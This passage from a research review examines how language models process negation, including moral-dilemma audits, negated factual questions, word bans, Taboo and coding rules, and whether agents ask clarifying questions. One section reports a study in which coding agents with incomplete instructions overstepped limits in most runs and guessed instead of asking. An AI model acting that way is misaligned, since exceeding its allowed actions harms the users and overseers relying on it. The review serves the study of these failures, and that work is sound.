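Individual dilemmas fit neither explanation well. In one, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The open-source models agreed every time that the soldier should fire and disagreed every time that the soldier should not, so their answers were consistent. The revision describes this as ignoring the "not", which seems to be a mistake, because a model that ignored it would have agreed with both statements. A model that disagreed with everything would have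 rejected both.

In the robbery dilemma, the open-source models agreed with "should" 52% of the time but never agreed with "should not". If they had ignored "not", they would have agreed with both about equally often. In both dilemmas, a negative statement always got a negative answer. Two dilemmas out of 14 are too few to establish a pattern, but these answers would make sense if "disagree" sometimes meant "no, he shouldn't".

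### What "no" means after a negative

In English, "yes" and "no" are both ambiguous as replies to a negative statement. If one person says "They shouldn't rob the store" and another answers "No", the second person may mean "No, they shouldn't" or "No, I think they should". French and German reduce this ambiguity with special words for contradicting a negative, *si* and *doch*. In Japanese, the usual word for "yes" confirms the negative statement, so a Japanese speaker may say "yes" where an English speaker would say "no".

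The ambiguity can easily cause an opposite-sense error when an agent checks what its user wants. Suppose the agent asks, "So you don't want me to keep the backups?" and the user types "No". The user may be confirming that the agent can delete the backups or objecting that it must keep them.

"Disagree" is clearer than "no", because people normally disagree with a statement. But the prompts in the smaller audit didn't specify what the model should agree or disagree with. They contained the dilemma followed by the proposal, with no question, and a request for a "decision". A model could reasonably use "disagree" to mean that it disapproved of the robbery. The model also had to write its decision before its reasons, so one that didn't reason beforehand couldn't work out what its answer would imply before giving it.

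The conversion also has a problem, because "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store" are contraries, so both can be false. Someone who thought the robbery was permissible but not a duty could consistently disagree with both, and so could someone who thought the question had no answer. Models had only two answers to choose from, so they couldn't express either view or decline to judge.

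### What people found when they read the answers

To find out what the forced answers had hidden, Elkins and Chun had two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the written reasons, and label the position each one took. The annotators agreed on 82% of the responses, and the project lead decided the rest.

The audit's conversion counted 102 of the 198 responses as supporting the action, but the annotators found real support in only 63. Of the other 39, 25 opposed the action, eight were undecided, five refused to answer or were invalid, and one held that the action was permissible but not required. Because only one response fell into that last category, the point about contraries matters little in practice. Errors in the other direction were also rare. About 1% of the responses that the conversion counted as opposed actually supported the action.

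The mistakes were concentrated where the audits had reported the most dramatic results. Of the 57 responses counted as disagreeing with the conditional negative, 26 were miscounted, compared with none of the nine counted as agreeing with a plain "should". The decision contradicted the reasons that followed it in 32% of the open-source models' responses, compared with less than 5% for the American and Chinese models.

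These corrections remove most of the headline effect. Averaged over the 16 models, support in the forced answers was roughly 28% for "should", 40% for "should not" and 65% for the conditional negative. In the annotators' readings, weighted to represent all the responses, it was 34%, 26% and 42%. Real support was therefore no higher under "should not" than under "should". Under the negative statements it was also similar in all three groups of models, between 32% and 36%, so the large gap between open-source and commercial models nearly disappears. The sample is small and the estimates are rough, but they make it implausible that small models favour the action three times out of four under "should not".

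However, the readings can't show why the models answered "disagree". When a model disagrees with "He should not rob the store" and then explains that robbery is wrong, it may have processed the "not" and used "disagree" to express disapproval of robbery. Or it may have ignored the "not", treated the sentence as a proposal to rob the store, and rejected it. The text would be the same in both cases. The second explanation is plausible because *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* shows that models sometimes ignore a "not" in plain factual questions.

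An automated check would probably have missed this. The researchers tried GPT-4o mini as a substitute for the annotators, and it agreed with them on 81% of the responses. But it never chose the labels for undecided or refusing responses, the ones that the forced choice had hidden.

### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

The July 2026 benchmark of 29 models gives some idea of how much the ambiguity of "not" can distort a test. Its questions are about logic, so they have right answers. For example, a model might read that Savir must be at a party, and then be asked whether it is "incorrect" that he will probably be there. A matching version replaces "incorrect" with "not correct". Taken literally, both versions mean the same thing, and the answer to both is "no".

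Across all the models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Some of the most capable models had the largest gaps:

| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" | Answers "yes" with prefix | Answers "yes" with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
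| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

Sonnet 4.6's 17.5% is far below chance, so its answers must mostly follow a consistent reading of the questions that the benchmark counts as wrong. If the questions are rhetorical ("Surely he will be there?"), the right answer is "yes" and each score is subtracted from 100%. Sonnet 4.6 then gets 82.5% and Opus 4.7 gets 79.2%, slightly better than they did with the prefix. This normal feature of English could explain the whole gap for these two models. It can't explain the gap for every model, since some scored close to 50% with "not" and their answers didn't clearly favor either reading.

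The result doesn't carry over directly to the audits, because a statement such as "He should not rob the store" isn't a rhetorical question and doesn't invite a "yes". The open-source models in the audits also had the opposite tendency, disagreeing too often. The benchmark does show that a test can record an error rate of over 80% when the model and the researchers merely disagree about what the answer means.

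A similar comparison would help identify the cause for moral questions. Researchers could replace "He should not rob the store" with "It would be wrong for him to rob the store", and replace the answers "agree" and "disagree" with "rob" and "don't rob". If changing the answers removed the effect, the cause would be the meaning of "disagree". If the effect survived that change but disappeared when the statement used "wrong", the models would be missing the "not". Neither audit made these comparisons.

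### Models that favour one answer

Some models lean towards "yes" or "no" even when a question contains no negation. In the same benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B, which was also in the larger audit, answered only 23% of the plain questions correctly when the right answer was "yes", but 93% when it was "no". A model that usually answers "no" would reject nearly every statement that someone should not do something, and so would seem to support doing it. Other small models lean towards "yes". Qwen3 0.6B got 99.7% of the "yes" questions right and 3% of the "no" questions.

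Larger models can have the same problem with moral questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Adding the two rates of "yes" and subtracting 1 gives a score like the one in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91, meaning it said "no" to almost everything. By varying the order of the options, Huang traced −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to "no" being listed last. With reasoning switched on, the score moved 0.70 closer to zero.

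This comparison misses a bias in some newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, scored close to zero, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model leaned towards whichever answer affirmed the question, with a score of +0.42. Cheung, who co-wrote an earlier study of this yes-or-no bias, told 404 Media that people don't seem to have it. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers.

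Letting models answer in their own words avoids much of this. Huang asked them what they would do, without listing options, and used two other models to classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. They occasionally disagreed about whether a reply had reached a decision.

### From judging a statement to following an instruction

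The audits asked models to judge what a repairman or a soldier should do, so they don't show that models disobey prohibitions given to them. In the first version of the smaller audit, Elkins and Chun blur this difference by writing that models treat "negated instructions" as affirmations. In the revision, they call the link to instructions a hypothesis that they did not test. They also chose dilemmas without a clear answer, whereas an instruction like "Do not approve this loan" leaves the model nothing to weigh up.

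How far these results apply to agents depends on why the models answered "disagree". An agent that receives "Do not approve this loan" either approves the loan or leaves it alone, without having to answer "agree" or "disagree". It could approve the loan if the models' answers came from missing the "not", but this problem wouldn't arise if they only used "disagree" in an unexpected sense.

The forced answers matter most when software acts on them directly. Suppose a bank's payment system shows a model the statement "This transfer should not go ahead" and releases the money if the model disagrees. If the model writes "disagree" and then explains that the transfer looks fraudulent, the system still releases the money. Here the 77% would be a better guide to the risk than the annotators' corrected figures, though only for models as small as those four. The bank could avoid the problem by asking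 the model to choose between "release" and "hold".

Commercial models from the same period did better, especially when they reasoned first. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 on the index without reasoning and 0.20 with it, although the larger audit found that reasoning helped some model families much less. The most recent models in the two audits include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Huang's study extends to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but it compares "approve" with "oppose" and doesn't test "not". None of these studies includes a GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable model, and the audits tested no large open-source models.

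## "What is not the capital of Spain?": how models process "not"

The moral audits couldn't show whether models had missed the "not" or had only used "disagree" in an unexpected way. Factual questions make this easier to check. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should give a different answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on a large set of such pairs. The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Models follow most direct prohibitions far more reliably, but they tend to fail when one answer or habit is much stronger than the alternatives.

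### Three measures in sequence

The researchers took questions from six existing benchmarks. Two cover general facts, two require reasoning over a set of documents, and two are about pictures. A program negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", producing questions such as "What isn't the capital of India?" GPT-5.6 Luna screened the results and rejected 17%, most often because "never" had changed the meaning to "at no time". The researchers kept about half of the remaining 105,048 examples for testing.

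They scored each model in three steps, and only cases that passed one step went on to the next:

1. Did the model answer the original question correctly?
2. If so, did its answer change when the question was negated?
3. If it changed, was the new answer the right kind of thing, such as a city for a question about capitals?

Because of this order, a model can't fail the second step by not knowing the original answer. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 52.3% of the original questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 54.3%. The table shows their results on the other two steps.

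| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Luna: answer changed | GPT-5.6 Luna: right kind | Claude Sonnet 5: answer changed | Claude Sonnet 5: right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 55.3% | 92.3% | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| RippleEdits (facts) | 43.6% | 89.5% | 51.0% | 97.0% |
| PhantomWiki (reasoning) | 39.1% | 95.4% | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| SynthWorlds (reasoning) | 31.6% | 100.0% | 34.9% | 92.1% |
| GQA (pictures) | 61.4% | 97.5% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
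| PTR (pictures) | 57.1% | 98.4% | 68.6% | 99.4% |
| Average | 48.0% | 95.5% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna would answer roughly 523 correctly, change about 251 of those answers when the question was negated, and repeat the other 272. When models changed their answers, the new answer was nearly always sensible. The best of the eight models was Gemma 3 27B, an open model that changed 62.6% of its answers, and the worst was Llama 3.1 8B, with 28.9%. The study includes no GPT-6 or Claude Fable model.

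### Why confident answers survive

Models repeated an answer to the negated question more often when they had given it a higher probability on the original question. One might expect the reverse, since a model that gives Madrid a high probability has the information it needs to rule Madrid out.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to how "not" changes the scores a model gives to possible answers. It lowers the original answer's score relative to the others, but not by enough to overturn a large lead. To use invented figures, if "not" always lowered the score of "Madrid" by 4 points relative to "Paris", a model that had favored "Madrid" by 2 points would now answer "Paris", but one that had favored it by 6 would still answer "Madrid".

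The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The link with confidence was stronger in some models than in others. The researchers also checked whether the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer supported it more strongly in the failed cases, and they did not find this in any of four models.

Models are also biased towards particular answers to negated questions, which the researchers call negation bias. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" whenever someone asks what is not a country's capital will be right about Spain and wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answers less often when the answer they were biased towards was also the original answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 34% of the time when the two matched and 53% when they didn't.

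### Following "not" through the network

To find out how "not" changes an answer, the researchers used activation patching, the kind of swap that Scott and colleagues made with word vectors. While a model processed one version of a question, they replaced one piece of its internal activity with the matching piece from the other version. If the answer shifts towards the other version's answer, that piece carries some of the difference between the two versions. A shift of 0% means the replacement had no effect, and 100% means it made the balance between the two answers match that of the other version.

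The most detailed results are for cases in which Gemma 3 12B, a model with 48 layers, successfully changed its answer. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, but "not" has little direct effect on that token. Patching the direct route from "not" to the last token shifted the balance by only 1.3%. Patching the route from "not" to the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", shifted it by 15.1% in layers 8 to 11. Patching the route from those words to the last token shifted it by 21.9% in layers 22 to 25, and the remaining words of the prompt had an equally large effect. The early layers therefore seem to combine "not" with other words, and the middle layers pass the result on.

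Negation makes much the same change at the last token whatever the question is about. The researchers averaged this change over many questions and subtracted it while the model processed new negated ones. Gemma then went back to its original answer in up to 49% of cases, compared with about 5% without the subtraction. The method worked less well on Qwen3.5 9B, raising the figure from 1% to 12%.

The change at the last token then has three effects in later layers:

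- **The original answer gets weaker.** An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads look back at "Spain" and retrieve "Madrid". In one of them, the share of attention going to such words fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases.
- **The kind of answer gets stronger.** Other heads look more at "the capital of", which supports cities in general. When the researchers removed one of these heads' output, all the cities lost support, not just the one the model had chosen.
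- **One alternative moves ahead.** Certain neurons, single units that work on one token at a time, favour particular answers such as "Paris". They tend to favour the same few answers whichever one the model is supposed to avoid, which would explain the negation bias.

Patching confirmed that these parts matter. Resetting five of the heads to their values from the original question shifted the balance by 21%. Resetting 256 neurons shifted it by 25%, and resetting both shifted it by 35% and brought back the original answer in 56% of cases. Resetting random sets of the same size had an effect of about 2% or less. The neurons do more than promote an alternative, though. Doubling negation's effect on them lowered the probability of both answers, and the original's fell much further.

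When Gemma wrongly repeated itself, the "not" produced the same changes, but they were too small to alter the answer. The head that retrieves the original answer still gave 17% of its attention to words like "Spain", about twice as much as in successful cases. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to the negation, 41% of 606 repeated answers changed.

The researchers cite an account of human negation in which people first think of Madrid and then use that to decide what to exclude. Gemma instead suppresses one answer and boosts a stock alternative, without any step that ensures the two are different.

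Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attribute the errors to a different part of the process. They gave six open models sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." and compared the scores the models gave to a right and a wrong ending. The right ending scored higher only 45% to 58% of the time, no better than guessing, although the "not" moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. They found that the models do build a representation of "not an amphibian", but that attention heads in later layers follow the simple association between "amphibian" and "frog". When they disabled attention in the later layers, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. Both studies found that models detect the "not" but often answer as if it were absent, though they disagree about whether the negation itself is too weak or something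 else overrides it.

### Training a model to respond more strongly

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The method takes the change that "not" already makes to these scores and multiplies it by a number β:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

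It chooses the smallest β, starting from 1, that puts another answer ahead of the original by as much as the original used to lead. In the example above, the original led by 2 points, and the negation's 4 points put "Paris" 2 points ahead, so β is 1. If the original had led by 6 points, putting "Paris" 6 points ahead would take 12 points, so β would be 3. Training the model to produce these target scores teaches it to respond more strongly to the negation where it was more confident.

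The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from PopQA. This raised the share of answers it changed from 58% to 97% on new PopQA questions and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks, with little effect on its general abilities. Simpler methods had worse side effects. Training the model on sample answers raised the share just as much, but the model then gave the same few answers to nearly every question. Two methods that penalised the original answer often produced the wrong kind of answer, such as something other than a city when the question asked for one.

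It isn't clear that this would help with instructions. On IFEval, a test of how well models follow checkable instructions, the model scored 80.2% before training and 80.4% after.

### Forbidding a word by naming it

A direct prohibition has to name what the model must avoid, and naming it may make the model more likely to say it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that have one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is ...". The model had to reply with a single word, and the prompt told it not to use the obvious one.

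Rana first measured P₀, the probability of the obvious word without the ban, and then collected 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place. This curve fits the 40,000 answers:

P(model uses the forbidden word) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

The curve gives about 5% when the word was very unlikely to begin with, 17% when its initial probability, P₀, was 0.5, and 45% when it was almost certain. Individual prompts varied widely around it.

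The ban sometimes made the forbidden word more likely. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model's top answer broke the ban and 13% of those where it didn't, or about 410 of the 2,500 prompts. In about 240 of those 410, the model avoided the word anyway. Naming a word is therefore a risk, but it doesn't explain most failures, because in 73% of them the ban left the word's probability unchanged or lowered it too little.

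By contrast, when the model used a banned word that had been unlikely at the start, the ban had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. This is partly a selection effect, because an unlikely word can only become the top answer if something raises its probability.

Attention does not appear to explain the failures. Rana found that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison and had several errors in its code, so Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version.

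Other studies also find that a banned concept stays active inside a model. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that a concept becomes easier to trigger immediately after an instruction not to mention it, especially if a long or related passage follows. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), the concept was easiest to recover from a model's internal activity when the prompt only mentioned it, harder when the prompt included an instruction to suppress it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. A ban therefore has some effect, but leaving the subject out of the prompt may work better.

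### Taboo and coding rules

In the party game Taboo, players describe a word without using the most obvious related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave models 194 cards from an Italian edition and allowed up to 30 words per description. Using another form of a forbidden word also broke the rules.

| Model | Kept to the rules without knowing them | Kept to the rules when told |
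|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | not given here | 97.4% |

Eight people who played the same game followed the rules 82% of the time when they spoke spontaneously and 97.5% when they had time to think, so the better models did about as well as people. gpt-oss-20b did much better when it reasoned first, and the only forbidden words it still used were related forms of the words on the card.

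The researchers also changed the software that picks each token so that it blocked the forbidden words. This raised Gemma's success rate to as much as 98.5%, and people found the resulting descriptions easier to guess than those from prompted models (38% against 23%). When a rule is just a list of words, a program can enforce it even if the model doesn't process "not" correctly.

In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models coding tasks with six rules each, two of which went against the way models usually write such code. Models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the unusual ones. How the rules were phrased, from terse tags to full sentences, made no measurable difference.

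In 36 of the 47 failures, the model broke a rule that required styling to go in a separate file. Two web design tasks had this rule, but models tend to write styling directly into each element of a page, and they did so in 17 of 21 runs of the first task and 19 of 21 runs of the second. The first task was partly unfair because another rule required everything to be in a single file.

Tang then tried eight other unusual rules with one model, and all nine failures involved a ban on `urllib`, a standard Python toolkit for working with web addresses. The model obeyed the ban when it opened connections but used part of the toolkit to split addresses into their parts. It may have interpreted the ban more narrowly than Tang did, which would make these failures a difference in interpretation rather than lapses.

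### Why the results differ so much

| Task | Default that the model has to resist | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negated question | The answer it gave to the original question | 29% to 63% |
| One-word answer, obvious word forbidden | Strong (P₀ of 0.8 or more) | 56% |
| One-word answer, obvious word forbidden | Weak (P₀ below 0.2) | 95% |
| Taboo description | Words that it would often use anyway | 72% to 97% |
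| Coding rule | Its usual way of writing the code | 90.5% |
| Coding rule | None | 99.8% |

The strength of the default explains much of the table, including the difference between the two rows on one-word answers and the two rows on coding. It probably also explains the higher failure rate on questions that a model answers confidently.

The strength of the default can't explain the Taboo results. Without the rules, the models used forbidden words in most of their descriptions, yet they usually avoided those words once told to. Taboo gave them more good alternatives than Rana's task did. A player who can't say "pasta" can describe spaghetti in many other ways. Rana's model had to give one word, and when the question was about the capital of France, obeying the ban usually meant giving a wrong answer. In some of those failures, the model had to choose between two instructions because it couldn't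 satisfy both.

The results also depend on the model tested. Rana tested one model with seven billion parameters, and the Taboo results show how much the outcome can change when a model of modest size uses reasoning.

An instruction such as "Do not approve this loan" resembles the easier tasks in that the model can always leave the loan alone, but it resembles the harder ones if the model has just approved 50 similar loans and now treats approval as the normal next step. No study in the table tested this kind of action.

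### Does positive wording help?

Common advice for writing prompts is to tell a model what to do rather than what to avoid. Tang repeats this advice but didn't test it. Two other studies tested it, with mixed results.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files that coding agents read before they start work. They worded it either positively (add a certain comment to every function you write or change) or negatively (never add or change a function without the comment). Claude Sonnet 5 followed the positive version in 71.6% of sessions and the negative one in 17.3%. Claude Opus 5 also did better with the positive version, by 78.0% to 70.7%, but this difference could be due to chance.

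The gap for Sonnet 5 is striking, but the researchers tested only one sentence of each type, and the negative one contains both "never" and "without". Sonnet 5 also did badly, at 35.6%, with a version that began "If you add or modify a Python function" and contained no negative.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, compared more ways of phrasing one rule, which set the exact length of an answer. These are the results for eleven models, with eight words as the example:

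| Wording | Followed |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly eight words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 28.9% |

The sentences with two negatives did about as well as the positive one, though they should have done worst if negatives were the problem. The three most successful versions all contain the phrase "exactly eight words", so the models may have been responding to a familiar phrase. The position of the number also matters. In a follow-up with nine models, the original positive sentence worked 54.9% of the time, but one that put the number at the end worked only 36.7%, barely better than the worst negative version (33.8%). Rewriting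 a prohibition as a positive instruction is therefore worth trying, but the new sentence needs testing as much as the old one.

### Could "Madrid" be a sensible answer?

Hardly anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", since almost every place in the world is a correct answer. A reader could reasonably suspect a typo for "What is now the capital of Spain?", a sensible question that differs by one letter. If models answer the question the user probably meant to ask, some of the repetition that Yoon and colleagues count as failure is a helpful correction.

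People seem to repair depth charge sentences in this way. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives a simpler example, "the mother gave the candle the daughter", which readers often understand as if "to" were missing.

The odds could easily favour treating "not" as a typo. Suppose that for every person who wants the name of a city that isn't Spain's capital, 10,000 want to know the capital, and that one in 10,000 of these types "not" instead of "now" (invented figures). The question is then equally likely to be a typo or deliberate. The benchmark's screening did not remove such questions, because its instructions were to judge whether a question was grammatical and ignore whether it was natural.

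Some evidence suggests that models lean towards plausible readings. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models more often interpreted implausible sentences as meaning something plausible when they had to do arithmetic while answering questions about them. But they interpreted many of the same sentences correctly without the arithmetic, so the errors look more like a result of overload than a considered guess about what the writer meant.

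Three findings suggest that repair can't explain all of the repetition. First, models show negation bias, which means they repeat an answer more often when it is their favourite. A model's preference for an answer gives no reason to suspect a typing error, although favourites may also be the best-known answers, which people ask about most. Second, a typing error can turn "now" into "not", but it can't produce "by no means". Comparing how often models repeat themselves with each of the four forms would be a good test of the objection. The form has some influence, because Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer with some negations and changed it with others on 150 of 400 questions. Third, models break bans that nobody could type by accident, such as Rana's instruction not to use the word "Paris" anywhere in the answer.

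The evidence from inside the models doesn't settle the matter, because a weak response to "not" could mean either that the model failed to apply it or that the model had learned to discount it in odd questions. A better test would give the model a reason for the question, for example by first saying that a quiz needs a wrong answer and then asking what is not the capital of Spain. If models still answered "Madrid", repair of an odd question would no longer explain the error.

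Until someone runs such a test, the figures of 37% to 71% are best read as an upper limit on how often these models fail to apply a "not" in questions of this type. The objection also applies to the proposed training, because a model that has learned to change its answer whenever it sees "not" would answer "Paris" to a user who mistyped "now". Replying "Madrid, if you meant 'now'" would help that user without misleading someone who meant the question literally.

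## Whether models ask or guess when an instruction is unclear

An agent that can't tell whether "Sanction the supplier" means suspend or approve can ask. To do that well, it has to notice that the instruction has two readings, judge whether the difference is worth interrupting someone for, and ask a question whose answer settles it. Current models often fail to ask. In one test on coding tasks, four recent models asked between 14% and 32% of the questions they needed to. Those tasks had missing details, however, and hardly any benchmark measures what models do when an instruction has opposite readings.

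### Noticing that there are two readings

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of sentences, about a third of them ambiguous. One sentence, "The novel has not been banned in many schools", can mean that many schools allow the novel or that not many have banned it. For each reading, linguists wrote a version of the sentence that allowed only that reading.

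When models had to rewrite ambiguous sentences so that each version had only one meaning, GPT-4 did best, but people judged its answers correct for only 32% of a sample of 50 sentences. The linguists' versions passed a similar check about 90% of the time. GPT-4 also judged whether statements such as "This may mean ..." and "This can only mean ..." were true, and was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it agreed both that the sentence could have either meaning and that each meaning was the only possible one.

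Later models have reported ambiguity more readily, but have not been much better at telling ambiguous instructions from clear ones. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote programming tasks to make them ambiguous and asked models whether each task was ambiguous. On one set of 164 tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the versions with an ambiguous word, but only 51% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about 94% of the clear originals. GPT-4 flagged 79% of the ambiguous versions and about 64% of the clear ones. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and asking whether a task is ambiguous may encourage a "yes".

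### How often models ask

Nobody asks a working agent whether its instructions are ambiguous, so it has to point out any ambiguity itself. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 419 programming tasks with one to three details removed from each, such as how to break ties. At each turn, the model could either ask one question or write the program.

The tasks had details deleted, and each needed about 1.65 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 on average, GPT-5 asked 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions weren't about the deleted details. Sonnet 4.5 didn't ask more with reasoning (0.24 questions). When a task lacked two details, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

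Not every deletion made a task ambiguous, so some of the questions the models didn't ask may have been unnecessary. One published example asks for a "shortest palindrome" that starts with a given text. The researchers deleted only a sample answer, and the remaining text still had one reading, so the model that wrote a longer palindrome simply made a mistake.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), members of the same group, tested newer models on these tasks and on 80 clear tasks in *CONTRA*. They let the models ask up to five questions per task and compared simple prompting with their own method, also called CONTRA. They counted a question as needed if it matched a deleted detail.

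| Model | Needed questions asked, simple prompt | Questions that were needed, simple prompt | Needed questions asked, CONTRA | Questions that were needed, CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | 20.6% | 34.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 59.3% | 36.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.8% | 44.7% | 44.3% | 58.7% |

The models used low reasoning effort, so these may not be their best results. Even with CONTRA, they left more than half of the needed clarifying questions unasked.

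Having a separate agent look for missing information also helps. In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed information from software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single agent solved 61.2% of the problems, while a system with one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code solved 69.4%. The gain was smaller in the CONTRA experiments, where this approach raised the average share of needed questions asked from 19% to 24%.

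### Judging whether the difference matters

CONTRA also checks whether the answer to a question would change the result. Yang and colleagues give the example of a program that returns items "filtered by" a threshold, which could mean keeping the items above it or those below it. To test a question about which is meant, CONTRA would write three programs for each answer, run all six on the same inputs, and keep the question only if the two groups reliably produced different outputs. Without this check, the share of questions that were needed fell from 36% to 28% with GPT-5-mini.

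A purchasing agent can't both suspend and approve a supplier to compare the results, although it could compare the two actions it would take. The check also doesn't measure how much a difference matters, so two programs that round numbers differently would pass it as easily as two that delete different files.

Some evidence suggests that agents pay too little attention to the damage their actions could do. Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents incomplete instructions for running software systems. In 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, the agents overstepped at least one limit on what they should do. Cues about the potential damage made them only slightly less likely to act.

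### Asking a question that settles it

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, tested the quality of agents' questions. They used GPT-4o to rewrite 750 programming problems in three ways:

- **Missing goal:** "return the sum of all even numbers" became "process them".
- **Missing premise:** a request for the shortest palindrome starting with a given text became a request for any palindrome using that text.
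- **Ambiguous term:** "sort" became "organize".

The prompt told agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess, so the results don't show how often agents ask unprompted. When conversations could run for several turns, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, Claude Opus 4.1 93% and CodeLlama-70B 39%. GPT5-Coder needed 1.5 turns on average to recover a requirement. Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4 because it tended to ask about one thing at a time and identify the next gap only afterwards.

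When told to "organize" a list by ID, GPT5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting and whether the order should be ascending or descending. CodeLlama sorted the list in ascending order without asking, which the researchers counted as a failure. But the original problem only said "sort" and didn't give the order either, so the uncertainty about the order didn't come from the ambiguous word "organize."

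When an instruction has two opposite readings, a good clarifying question names both actions, such as "Should I suspend the supplier or approve it?" Repeating the ambiguous word ("Do you want me to sanction the supplier?") or asking for more details in general does not resolve the ambiguity. The agent then has to use the answer. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build whole programs from vague descriptions and found that the main difficulty was keeping track of clarified requirements and turning them into working code.

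### Few benchmarks contain opposite readings

Most of these benchmarks test missing details, which can leave dozens of possible programs rather than two opposite ones.

| Benchmark | What makes the wording unclear | Opposite readings |
|---|---|---|
| AmbiEnt | Words, grammar, negation scope and implied meaning | Some, such as "next December" meaning this year or next |
| Orchid, by Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous words and grammar, missing details | At least the "filtered by" example |
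| ClarEval | Missing goals and premises, vague words | Not by design |
| ClarifyCodeBench | Deleted details | Only where a deletion leaves two opposite options |
| *Ask or Assume* | Missing information | Not by design |

None of the published results gives a separate score for instructions with opposite readings. The closest test of agents is *AgentAbstain*, which includes ambiguous verbs such as "finalize" and "clear".

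An instruction with two opposite readings could be easier to clarify than one with missing details, because the model only has to ask which of the two is meant. But the ambiguity may be harder to notice. A request to "process" a list obviously lacks detail, whereas "Sanction the supplier" looks complete even though "sanction" can mean either approve or penalize.

### When a question is worth its cost

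A simple rule tells an agent when to ask:

ask if *p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent has chosen the wrong reading, *L* is the loss from acting on that reading, and *c* is the inconvenience of asking. The examples below use invented figures and measure both *L* and *c* in minutes of someone's time.

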